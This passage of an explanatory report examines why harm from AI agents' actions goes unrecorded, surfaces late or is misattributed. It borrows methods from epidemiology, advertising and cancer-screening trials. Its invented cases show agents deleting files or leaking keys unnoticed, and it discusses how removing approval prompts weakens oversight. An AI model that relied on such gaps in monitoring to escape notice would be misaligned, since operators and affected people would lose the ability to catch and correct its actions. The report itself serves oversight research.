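# Harm from AI agent actions that goes unrecorded, surfaces late or is blamed on something else

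## How harm from an agent's action goes uncounted

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as a shell (a text window for typing commands), a web browser, a payment account or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). A chatbot only returns text, so a bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete a file or place an order itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that agents are both useful and risky because they work with less human oversight, so a misreading of what the user wanted can turn straight into an action.

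Harm from an AI agent's action may never be counted. Much of it is off-platform harm, meaning it occurs in systems whose records the agent's vendor or product team does not see. The people harmed may notice late, blame something else, or stop using the product without reporting the harm. Any figure for how often agents cause damage is therefore based on the cases that someone noticed, traced to the agent and recorded.

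### One action, from instruction to effect

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does the planning. The model produces only text, so software around it, which the study calls the harness, turns that text into actions and the results back into input for the model. The harness may also wait for a person's approval before carrying out an action.

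In a hypothetical case, an office manager at a small firm asks an agent to "free up some space on the shared drive". The harness sends the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, to list all folders by size and date. The harness forwards the call to the storage company's API and returns the list to the model. The model then issues a call to delete a folder named "2023-old", which holds the firm's only copies of a client's signed contracts. The call carries the office manager's access rights, so the storage system deletes the folder and returns a success code. The agent's closing message reads "Done, 40 GB freed".

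Nothing malfunctioned, and no error message appeared. There may be two records of the deletion. One is the transcript, the stored record of one agent run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The other is the storage company's audit log, a record of who did what and when, kept for later checking. The log entry correctly lists the office manager's account as having deleted the folder at 14:07, but it contains no sign that an agent was involved.

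The firm in this case is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets an agent to work and holds the account it runs on. People who run an agent for themselves are both user and operator. The model vendor is the company that hosts the model behind the agent and sees the calls made to that model. The affected party is whoever bears the harm. Here that is the firm and perhaps its client, but in other cases it may be a stranger who has never heard of the agent.

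### The steps from action to counted harm

Public health officials have long had to count events they mostly don't see. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* describes what must happen before a case of food poisoning is confirmed and reported. The sick person must seek medical care, someone must send a specimen to a laboratory, the laboratory must test for the right germ and find it, and someone must report the result to the health authorities. Some cases are missed along the way, so epidemiologists multiply the confirmed count to account for them. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* distinguishes people who never seek care, some because they have no symptoms, from people who seek care but whose cases never enter the surveillance system.

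Harm from an agent has a similar chain to pass:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. They notice it in time. The detection delay is the time between the agent's action and the moment somebody notices the harm. It has to fit inside the observation window, the period during which an experiment or dashboard counts outcomes. It also has to be shorter than the life of the logs, or nobody can check what happened.
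3. Somebody connects the harm to the agent. Attribution means connecting a harm to the agent run, and the operator, that caused it.
4. Somebody reports it to a person or body that keeps count, such as the product team, a regulator or a public database.
5. The user is still in the data. Users who cease to use a product are its churn. If they leave because of the harm, figures for the remaining users look better than they should. This is survivorship bias, the error that comes from measuring only those who remain after some have dropped out for reasons tied to the outcome.

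One missed step can be enough to keep a case from being counted, so losses add up across the steps even when each one works fairly well. Harm from agents is also harder to identify than food poisoning in one respect. A laboratory can find *Salmonella* in a specimen, but no routine test can show that an agent played a part in a folder's disappearance.

Whether harm from an agent's action is counted depends a good deal on how the people affected explain it. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a classic article in the sociology of law, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe how people must perceive an injury before it can become a grievance, and how only some grievances become disputes. They call the stages naming, blaming and claiming, and regard each as subjective and unstable. An office manager who thinks "I should have been clearer" after an agent's mistake has named the loss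 but blamed the wrong party, and so doesn't complain about the agent.

### Unrecorded, delayed and misattributed harm

Harm goes unrecorded when nobody notices it, or when the people who notice don't tell anyone who keeps a count. Suppose a colleague looks for the client's contracts, finds the folder gone, spends a day getting fresh copies and tells no one outside the office. The firm has lost a day's work and some standing with its client, but the agent's product team still counts the run as a success.

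Delayed harm surfaces only after the observation window has closed or the relevant records have expired. For example, a developer asks an agent to publish a small project, and the agent uploads the code along with a settings file that contains the key to the company's cloud account. The project works, and the developer gives the session a top rating. Eleven weeks later, a stranger finds the key and rents servers at the company's expense. A 30-day product experiment would have ended weeks earlier, with the developer counted as a satisfied user.

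The transcript may also be gone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. A key leaked in an ordinary coding session might well not be flagged as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

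Misattributed harm is harm that people notice but blame on the wrong cause or party. For example, a user asks an agent to reorder printer cartridges, and it buys ones for a different model. When the parcel arrives a week later, the user assumes the shop made a mistake and sends it back, and the shop records the return as a customer error. The shop's count of customer errors is then slightly too high, and any count of agent errors is slightly too low. People can also blame an agent for a fault that lay elsewhere.

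The categories overlap in practice. The longer harm takes to surface, the more other things have changed, and the easier it is to blame one of those changes.

### Who sees what

| Party | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the agent's closing message, and the result if they check it | Tool calls they did not read; effects on other people's systems |
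| Operator | The agent's settings and tools, and the transcripts if it stores them | What happens in an outside system after a call returns "success" |
| Model vendor | Text entering and leaving the model, with times and the account | Whether an action took effect; software on the operator's machines |
| Service acted upon | The requests, and the accounts and network addresses behind them | The instruction behind a request; the model, the session and often the fact that an agent sent it |
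| Outsider who is harmed | The loss | The operator, the vendor and often any sign of an agent |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) traces the attribution problem to the way evidence is split between the agent's vendor and the affected service. The vendor has detailed logs tied to accounts, but sees only what crosses its own API. The service has the harmful requests, but nothing in them identifies the vendor, session or account behind the agent. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's API. That company cannot tell from the traffic whose agent it was. The vendor has the matching session among many others, but no efficient way to find it from an outside complaint.

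They think such cases can be solved. Investigators can combine platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process, and human attackers pose the same difficulty. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. That effort is reasonable after a major intrusion, but hardly anyone will make it for something as small as a box of printer cartridges.

An AI vendor can lack the data to tell what its customers' agents did. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, and it could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample went through. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

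The same study estimated that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. A Claude model made that estimate from the context of each call, so it is a judgement about how an action looked when the agent took it. Whether the deletion of "2023-old" is reversible depends on whether the firm has a backup, and the text of the call may not show this.

Pooling these records would close much of the gap, but the parties have good reasons to keep them separate. Ezell and colleagues note that activity logs can contain personal and other sensitive information, and they want retention policies that balance investigators' needs against privacy and storage costs. Even a complete transcript can omit relevant facts. If an agent works through a browser, for example, the stored snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session.

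### What counts as an AI incident

The most widely used definition comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

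- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an AI hazard, and near misses belong there.

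As written, the basic definition is broad. It sets no minimum amount of harm, and Perset and Aranda class financial loss as harm to property. The lost contracts would qualify, and the cartridges arguably would too. The published key would be a hazard until the stranger used it, and an incident after that.

In practice, for harm to be counted, somebody has to know about it and be able to tie it to an AI system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields for an incident report and makes seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The colleague who found the folder missing could provide a title and a description, but she could not state how an AI system was related to the loss because she does not know that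 one was involved.

The OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events among them into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate event. The OECD acknowledges that the result is probably a subset of all incidents and has been developing a route for direct submissions. A mishap without a visible victim gives journalists nothing to write about, so it does not reach the monitor through the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the monitor's trends as shifts in the share of media coverage, and a theme can lose coverage without becoming rarer.

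*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, warns that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents that involve children, adds that slowly accumulating harm rarely produces a single event for anyone to report. A thousand small wrong purchases by an agent would also be unlikely to produce such an event.

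Even a catalogue made specifically for agents can leave harm uncounted. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and compiled 487 records, excluding 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a supporting source. In 336 of the records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those involved harm to a real party. Kumar and colleagues say this 24% describes how events came to light and is not an estimate of risk. They also code a case as realized harm only if a source establishes that someone suffered a consequence. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but a flaw that hurt customers without being noticed can get the same label as one that hurt nobody.

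### Why product teams care

A team deciding whether to let an agent do more has to weigh the benefits against the harms, and the benefits are much easier to measure. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A Claude model judged success from the sessions themselves. Customers also loosen the controls as they gain experience, with full automatic approval rising from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

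If someone scores an agent's session as a success in December, that score cannot reflect a harm that surfaces elsewhere in March. Some benefits also go uncounted, such as an outage that never happened because an agent fixed a bug, so the errors may run in both directions. But time saved and tasks finished show up in the product's data at once, while a harm is counted only if it gets through every step from being noticed to being reported.

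The decision can also change the count. Suppose the team removes the prompt that asks users to approve each deletion. Sessions get faster and users complain less about interruptions. But the office manager might have seen the words "delete 2023-old" in that prompt, so removing it can increase the number of lost folders while reducing the share that anybody notices.

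## Statistical theory: delay and wrong attribution

The share of harms that anyone records is the product of the chances of passing each step:

recorded rate = true rate × P(surfaced) × P(attributed | surfaced) × P(reported | surfaced and attributed)

The vertical bar means "given", and a harm has surfaced if somebody notices it before the observation window closes. The formula would need another factor to account for harmed users who leave the product.

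People may trace 40% of the harms that surface within two weeks but far fewer of those that surface in the third month, so a team can't apply the attribution rate it measures on early cases to late ones.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent causes 100 harms, spread evenly over a 14-day experiment. The detection delay follows an exponential distribution, so somebody is equally likely to notice an undetected harm on any given day, however old it is. The median delay is 30 days, so the daily rate λ is ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023.

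In a window of T days, a harm that occurs on day t has T − t days left in which to surface, and its chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−λ(T−t)). Averaging this over the whole window gives:

share surfaced by day T = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For T = 14, the share is 14.6%, or about 15 of the 100 harms. A harm on the first day has a 28% chance of surfacing in time, and one on the last day has almost no chance. If people attribute 40% of the surfaced harms to the agent and report 30% of those, the expected number of reported harms is 100 × 0.146 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 1.7. The team would record no harms in roughly one in six such experiments.

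A team can lengthen the window by running the experiment for longer, or by ending it on day 14 and continuing to count the harm that those 14 days caused. The table assumes 100 harms in either case.

| Last day of counting | Longer experiment: surfaced | Longer experiment: recorded | 14-day experiment, longer count: surfaced | 14-day experiment, longer count: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 1.7 | 15 | 1.7 |
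| 30 | 28 | 3.3 | 41 | 4.9 |
| 90 | 58 | 7.0 | 85 | 10.2 |
| 180 | 76 | 9.2 | 98 | 11.8 |
| 365 | 88 | 10.6 | 100 | 12.0 |

Continuing to count after the experiment ends works better than running a longer experiment, which keeps producing new harms that have little time to surface. Neither approach can exceed 12, because people attribute and report only 12% of the harms that surface (40% × 30%). The table also generously assumes that people trace late harms as often as early ones. If they traced only 20% of the harms that surfaced after day 14, counting until day 90 would record 6 harms instead of 10.

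Most product teams want to compare two versions of an agent. If all three chances are the same for both versions, the ratio between the expected counts is correct even though both counts are too low. But a change such as removing approval prompts can alter the chances too. Suppose removing the prompts raises the number of harms from 100 to 150 and lowers attribution from 40% to 25%. The expected count then falls from 1.7 to 1.6, so the more harmful version looks very slightly safer.

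### Correcting for delay

Epidemiologists face the same delay problem when they count cases during an outbreak. They correct for it by nowcasting, which means estimating how many cases have occurred but not yet been recorded. They arrange past reports in a grid, with a row for each day on which cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are complete, but the recent ones contain only the cases that were reported quickly. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the filled part of the grid as a "reporting triangle", which nowcasting completes into a square. Until the missing entries are estimated, the total for a recent day is biased downward, as *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) explains.

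The simplest correction is to divide the team's count by the share of harms that normally surface by the end of the window. If that share is 14.6%, dividing the 1.7 recorded harms by 0.146 gives about 12, the number the team would have recorded if it had waited long enough. The correction does not recover the other 88, because their victims blamed something else or did not tell anyone who was counting.

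Even that partial correction depends on knowing how long harm takes to surface, and estimating this from the cases already known is misleading. Harm that takes two months to surface can't be among the complaints on day 14. This is called right truncation, and ignoring it can make the average delay look too short, according to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024). In the worked example, the true average delay is 43 days, but the harms that surface by day 14 have an average delay of only 4.4 days. A team that used 4.4 days as the true average would conclude that about 70% of the harm had surfaced. It would then estimate a total of 21 harms from the 15 that had surfaced, when the true total is 100.

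The same guide distinguishes truncated cases, which are missing from the data until the later event happens, from censored cases, which are in the data but whose outcomes aren't known yet. A list of complaints is truncated, while a list of every agent run, including the many that nobody has complained about, is censored. The list of runs is more useful because it shows how many could still turn out badly.

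Delays can also change. The mpox study assumed a maximum delay and fitted its model only to the most recent data, over a period as long as that delay, so that the estimate could follow changes in reporting. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), on COVID-19 deaths, describes a simpler approach that multiplies a number for each week by a fixed probability for each delay. That approach had worked for dengue and influenza, but it works less well when delays change during an epidemic. The delay before harm from an agent surfaces could change with every model update, or when a code-hosting site starts scanning for leaked keys.

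Online advertising offers a closer parallel, because it deals with individual actions. An advertiser wants to know what share of clicks lead to a purchase, known as a conversion, but the purchase can come up to a month later. A click from yesterday without a purchase may be a failure or may just be recent. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, handled this by adding a second model, for the delay. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the probability that a click ever converts, and let the delay be exponential with rate λ. Then:

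- a click that converted after d days contributes p × λe^(−λd) to the likelihood
- a click that has not converted after a days contributes (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second expression covers both the chance that an unconverted click will never convert and the chance that it will convert later. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the whole set of clicks most probable. Both parameters can vary with the advertisement and the user. Treating every unconverted click as a failure makes the estimate of p too low.

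The same formulas work for agent runs, with harm in place of purchases. Suppose that 2% of runs do harm and that the median delay is again 30 days. After 14 days without a complaint, the probability that a run has done harm that has not yet surfaced is (0.02 × 0.72) / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.72), or about 1.5%. After 90 days it is about 0.25%. Two weeks without a complaint is therefore weak evidence that a run was harmless.

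The model's assumptions fit advertising better than they fit AI agents. Safari and colleagues list several, including that the conversion probability stays fixed over time and that almost no conversions happen after a cut-off, which was 30 days in their data from the advertising company Criteo. They also note that estimates of the delay can be quite biased when most outcomes are still unknown, as they would be early in an experiment. The exponential curve may also be wrong. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real conversion delays are often periodic, and they built a version of the model that learns the shape of the delay from the data. Harm from agents may well come to light in batches too, for instance when an annual audit turns up several missing folders at once.

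A better curve does not help with harm that never surfaces. If 2% of runs do harm and half of that harm never surfaces, the records look the same as if 1% of runs did harm and all of it surfaced, and collecting more of this data would not distinguish the two cases. Advertisers mostly avoid the problem because a purchase leaves a record on their own site, whereas a deleted folder may leave nothing that anyone connects with the agent.

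### Missed cases and false blame

The chain formula treats attribution as a filter that only loses cases. In fact people also blame agents for things they didn't do, so attribution is closer to a medical test that produces both missed cases and false alarms. If A harms caused by the agent surface alongside B mishaps with other causes, then:

harms blamed on the agent = s × A + f × B

Here s is the share of the agent's harms that people correctly blame on it, and f is the share of other mishaps that they wrongly blame on it. Suppose that, alongside the 15 surfaced harms, the users in the example also have 400 ordinary mishaps, such as files they deleted themselves or orders that shops got wrong. With s at 40% and f at 2%, people blame the agent for 6 of its own harms and 8 mishaps it didn't cause. The total of 14 is close to the true 15 only by luck, and more than half of those 14 cases are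 wrongly blamed on the agent.

A team that knew both error rates could estimate how many mishaps the agent caused from the number blamed on it. With N surfaced mishaps of every kind, the estimate is (blamed − f × N) / (s − f), which here is (14 − 8.3) / 0.38, or 15. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the team believed f was 3% instead of 2%, the same 14 cases would give an estimate of 4. To find the error rates, somebody has to investigate a sample of mishaps thoroughly enough to be sure of the cause, including mishaps that nobody has blamed on the agent.

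Both errors also make it harder to compare versions. If a new version doubles the agent's surfaced harms from 15 to 30, the number blamed on the agent rises from 14 to 20, an increase of 43% instead of 100%. Medical trials face the same problem when deciding what people died of. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, from a British trial of prostate cancer screening, notes that errors unrelated to the trial group will at worst modestly understate the effect. Errors that are more common in one group can bias the result in either direction. The trial therefore had a panel of experts judge each death without knowing which group the person had been in.

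An agent team could copy this by hiding the agent's version from the people who review complaints. That would help, but the version can still affect their judgments through the evidence they read. *Verification of the cause of death in the trial of early detection*, on breast cancer screening in the UK, describes how this happened in two earlier trials. Reviewers didn't know who had been screened, but they considered the cancer's stage at diagnosis, which screening is meant to change. Similarly, if a new version of an agent writes more reassuring closing messages, reviewers who read them may clear that version more often.

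### Counting harm from all causes

Random assignment lets a team compare versions without judging individual cases. The team assigns users to the old or new version at random and counts every mishap in each group, whatever its cause. People in both groups delete their own files and receive wrong parcels at the same rate on average, so those mishaps cancel out in the comparison. Any remaining systematic difference is due to the version. A survey would ask "Have you lost any files this month?" without mentioning the agent.

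This removes only the attribution factor from the chain. Somebody still has to notice the loss in time and tell the team, and the team has to follow both groups equally well. The comparison also misses harm to strangers, who are in neither group. The result is a net figure. If the new version loses 15 folders and saves 15 others that users would have deleted by mistake, the difference is zero, which is correct for the overall effect but doesn't show the team that there are losses to fix.

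The main drawback is noise. Suppose 400 ordinary mishaps surface in each group during the fortnight and the new version adds 15 to its group. If mishaps occur independently, chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 29 (one standard deviation), so nobody could pick out the extra 15. Reviewers who could identify the agent's harms perfectly would find 15 cases in the new version's group and none in the other.

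Waiting for late harm helps only up to a point, because ordinary mishaps keep accumulating as well. Suppose both groups use the old version after day 14. By day 90, the new version's excess has grown to 85 and the typical difference due to chance has grown to 72, so the excess is clearly easier to detect than it was earlier. By day 365, the excess is 100, but the typical difference due to chance has doubled to 145.

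Counting only one kind of harm can recover much of the lost precision. If all 15 extra harms are lost folders and only 25 folders per group go missing for other reasons, the team compares 40 lost folders with 25, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 8. The team still doesn't have to decide who deleted each folder, but it has to guess beforehand what kind of harm the agent will do.

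### The debate over cancer screening

Cancer researchers have argued about this choice for more than two decades. Screening trials usually count deaths from the cancer that the test looks for. *All-cause mortality in randomized trials of cancer screening* (Black, Haggstrom and Welch, 2002) challenged that practice and identified two sources of error, which *Statistical issues in randomized trials of cancer screening* (Baker, Kramer and Prorok, 2002) also describes. In slippery linkage, screening or the treatment that follows causes a death, for example by perforating the colon, but nobody attributes the death to screening. This makes screening look better than it is. In sticky diagnosis, doctors who are unsure why a patient died tend to name a cancer they already know about. Since screening finds more cancers, this inflates the count of cancer deaths in the screened group and makes screening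 look worse than it is.

Closely similar errors occur in attributing harm to agents. An office makes a linkage error when it blames a colleague for a folder that the agent deleted. If users blame an agent for every missing file because they know it was running, that knowledge has biased their diagnosis.

Black, Haggstrom and Welch compared deaths from the target cancer with deaths from all causes in 12 randomised screening trials: seven of mammography, three of stool tests for bowel cancer and two of chest X-rays. According to MDedge's *Do disease-specific mortality effects correlate with all-cause mortality effects in cancer screening*, a summary for doctors, the two measures went in different directions in five of the trials. Three of those five had reported a statistically significant drop in deaths from the target cancer, while deaths overall were unchanged or higher.

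That pattern could mean that screening was killing some people while saving others, or it could be chance. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, agree that counting all deaths avoids both biases, but point out that even the most common cancers cause only 3–4% of deaths. Cutting deaths from one such cancer by 20% would therefore reduce all deaths by at most 0.8%, which ordinary variation in deaths from heart disease and other causes can easily hide. Because the count of all deaths is so noisy, a mismatch between the two measures in five of 12 trials is weak evidence of hidden deaths.

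The measured effect of screening on overall deaths also depends on how long people are followed. In a simulated lung cancer trial by Heijnsdijk and colleagues, the screened group had 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 people after 15 years but no fewer after 40, because nearly everyone had died by then. They found only one real trial of screening for a single cancer with a significant fall in overall deaths, an American lung cancer trial in which lung cancer deaths were 20% lower and all deaths 7% lower. Trials like this enrol heavy smokers, among whom lung cancer causes a large share of deaths, so deaths from other causes obscure the effect less.

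The all-cause measure still has supporters. Penston (2011) argued for it in a *BMJ* debate, in *Should we use total mortality rather than cancer specific mortality*, and Prasad and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer screening has never been shown to "save lives"*, wrote that overall mortality should be the benchmark. They argue that patients want screening to lengthen their lives, not only to change the recorded cause of death.

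Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the most substantial recent reply in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*. They reason that if screening prevents cancer deaths without extending life, deaths from other causes must rise to offset this, and researchers can look for that rise directly. They pooled 17 trials with 1.3 million participants and found that deaths from causes other than the target cancer were 0.2% higher in the screened groups (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 0.9%). They conclude that researchers should count the two kinds of death separately and that screening saves lives.

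Their result is reassuring for lung and breast cancer, where a 20% cut in deaths from the target cancer would lower all deaths by about 5.1% and 1.6%, respectively. For bowel and prostate cancer, the same cut would lower all deaths by about 0.7% and 0.8%, slightly less than the 0.9% rise that the data can't rule out. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that pooling different kinds of screening could also hide a harm specific to one of them. They also note that wrongly recorded causes of death can exaggerate both the benefit and the harm. If doctors record some cancer deaths in the screened group as heart disease, cancer deaths look too low and other deaths too high by the same number, but the total stays correct.

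This makes separate counts useful for agents as well. If people blame the agent for fewer harms under a new version while mishaps with "other causes" rise by a similar number, the version has probably changed what people blame rather than how much goes wrong. But the second count is nearly as noisy as the total, so it will reveal only large shifts.

Baker and colleagues had proposed a similar compromise in 2002. They kept cancer death as the main outcome, but wanted reviewers to check the death records carefully and include any deaths caused by screening or treatment. Researchers would also publish every other cause of death by group. If one of those causes was significantly more common in one group, they would recheck the records for errors and, if they found none, consider whether screening was responsible. In an agent experiment, researchers might re-examine "deleted by a colleague" if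 that explanation became much more common among users of the new version.

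## Product experiments: harmed users who leave

By randomly assigning users to two versions of an agent, a team can compare the harm from each version without deciding what caused each mishap. This works only if the team keeps track of everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the agent because it harmed them.

An A/B test randomly assigns some users to the current version of a product (the control group) and others to a changed version (the treatment group), then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the change.

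That reasoning holds for the groups as the team first drew them, but it can fail for the people who remain at the end, since the change may have affected who stayed. Microsoft Research's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) illustrates this survivorship bias with the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised the American military on aircraft armour during the Second World War. The army wanted to reinforce the parts of returning planes that had the most bullet holes. Wald recommended reinforcing the parts with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back.

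### A worked example

In this invented example, a team assigns 10,000 users to each of two versions of an agent. The control users all stay, suffer no harm and each give the agent 10 tasks a week. The new version asks for fewer approvals and harms 200 of its users. Of those, 120 leave and 80 stay but cut back to 6 tasks a week each. The other 9,800 like the faster version and each give it 10.3 tasks a week.

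| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users still active | 10,000 | 9,880 |
| Tasks in the week | 100,000 | 101,420 |
| Tasks per active user | 10.00 | 10.27 |
| Tasks per assigned user | 10.00 | 10.14 |

Dividing by active users makes the gain look almost twice as large as it is. Dividing by everyone assigned gives the correct figure, which is still a gain. The unharmed users did 2,940 extra tasks, and the harmed ones did 1,520 fewer. But this measure counts a user who left after losing a client's contracts only as a loss of ten tasks a week. The net gain of 1,420 tasks is about 7 per harmed user. If the average harm outweighed the value of 7 tasks, the new version did more damage than good that week.

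Surveying only active users would not correct this. Even if they all answered accurately, 80 of 9,880 would report harm, or 0.8%, when the true rate is 2%.

The gap widens if the harm continues. Suppose the new version harms 2% of its remaining unharmed users each week, and those it harms react as before.

| Week | Treatment users still active | Tasks per active user | Tasks per assigned user |
|---|---|---|---|
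| 1 | 9,880 | 10.27 | 10.14 |
| 2 | 9,762 | 10.23 | 9.99 |
| 4 | 9,534 | 10.16 | 9.69 |
| 8 | 9,105 | 10.02 | 9.12 |

After eight weeks, the treatment group is doing 9% less work than the control group, yet its active users still look slightly busier.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, describe the same pattern for a streaming service that wants to show advertisements between streams. They took 14 days of real click data from 41,768 users who had all received the same version, then added a simulated treatment that temporarily raised ad clicks but drove users away. An ordinary analysis of the first week showed a gain of 0.32 on their click measure, and the estimated long-term effect on active users was close to zero, at 0.02. But the estimated remaining value of a user fell by 0.70. This value is the sum, over future dates, of the clicks expected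 from an active user multiplied by the chance that the user is still there. Because the churn was simulated, the study shows that active-user figures can hide a loss but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Microsoft's experiments

Microsoft runs thousands of A/B tests a year, and its staff have written about how missing users distort the results. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists survivorship bias among four problems with long tests. Another is unstable cookies, the identifiers that a website stores in a browser. Someone who deletes a cookie can look like one user who left and another who just arrived. The paper warns that these problems may affect a long test's result more than the change being tested does.

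They also give an example of harm that first looks like success. If a search engine's results get worse, people have to search more often, so its share of all searches rises. Later, more people abandon it. A team that looked only at the early figures would prefer the worse version.

*A/B Testing at Scale* (Dmitriev, 2016), a set of slides, describes users who stay to the end of a long test as very different from the average user. It also reports that several long-term experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, found small changes or none. This is some evidence that short tests are usually adequate for search features, but it is weaker evidence about agents, which can do harm that poor search results rarely do, such as losing a user's files. A comparison among the remaining users could also look stable because dissatisfied users had left.

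*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test of a new way of ranking results. The team split users by whether they had seen "deeplinks", extra links under a search result. Average visits per user rose in both groups, but the new ranking had no detectable effect on visits overall. The averages rose because fewer people saw deeplinks under the new ranking. The people who moved out of the deeplinks group were less active than that group's average but more active than the other group's, so their move raised both averages. If harmed users who leave an agent were light users to begin with, their leaving can raise the average for active users in the same way.

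An average per page or per session can also mislead when the mix of pages or sessions changes. When MSN, Microsoft's news site, began opening links in a new browser tab, the average loading time of its homepage rose by 8.32%, although the page had not become slower. Readers no longer had to press the back button to return to it, so there were 7.8% fewer page loads, and the missing ones were mostly fast reloads. An agent's error rate per session could similarly fall because users had stopped giving it difficult jobs.

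Users missing from an experiment's results may have been highly engaged rather than unhappy. Microsoft Research describes an experiment in which MSN increased the number of slides in a picture carousel from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some users had clicked so much that a filter classed them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team fixed the filter, the result reversed. This problem is worth checking for when testing agents, since an agent working quickly through a website can easily look like a bot.

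Records can go missing even when the user stays. When Skype tested a new way to deliver notifications to its iPhone app, some call figures changed unexpectedly. The new method kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, which gave it time to send usage records that it would otherwise have lost. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend measuring such losses by comparing the app's records with the server's. An agent that damages a user's network settings could have the opposite effect and stop the user's computer from sending the records that would show the damage.

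Harmed users who stay can also increase activity. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which MSN replaced a button for Outlook.com, its webmail service, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks across the page by 4.7%. The experimenters concluded that people were clicking repeatedly because the button no longer did what they expected, and stopped the test early. In the worked example, if the 80 harmed users who stayed had needed 20 tasks each to repair the damage, the average per active user would have been 10.38, higher than the 10.3 for users whom the agent had not harmed.

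### Who is in the test to begin with

Short tests over-represent frequent users, because occasional users may not visit during the test. In an example from Wang et al. (2019), light users have a 50% chance of visiting a website each day, and heavy users make up two-thirds of the sample in a one-day test, which is more than their share of all users. Doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias. It also gives harmed users more time to leave, which can increase the bias caused by their absence.

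*Misadventures in experiments for growth*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, points out that a new product's early users may be technically skilled enough to work around an obstacle that makes ordinary customers give up. A test on those early users can therefore miss that the product is driving away the people it is meant for. Early users of agents may also be more likely to keep backups and to read what the agent is about to do, in which case the same mistakes would harm them less.

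The blog's remedy is to reweight the results. In its invented example, a music shop's early customers are mostly electronic dance music fans. A new page layout raises sales from 4% to 6% of page views but deters other customers. When dance fans are weighted at 4%, their share of the wider market, sales under the new layout are only 1.7% of page views. An agent team could reweight by experience or occupation in the same way.

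Reweighting can't easily correct for the loss of harmed users. It uses the remaining users to represent absent users with the same recorded characteristics, so it works only if both groups had similar experiences. A bookkeeper who left because the agent deleted a ledger had a very different experience from one who stayed.

### Following everyone assigned

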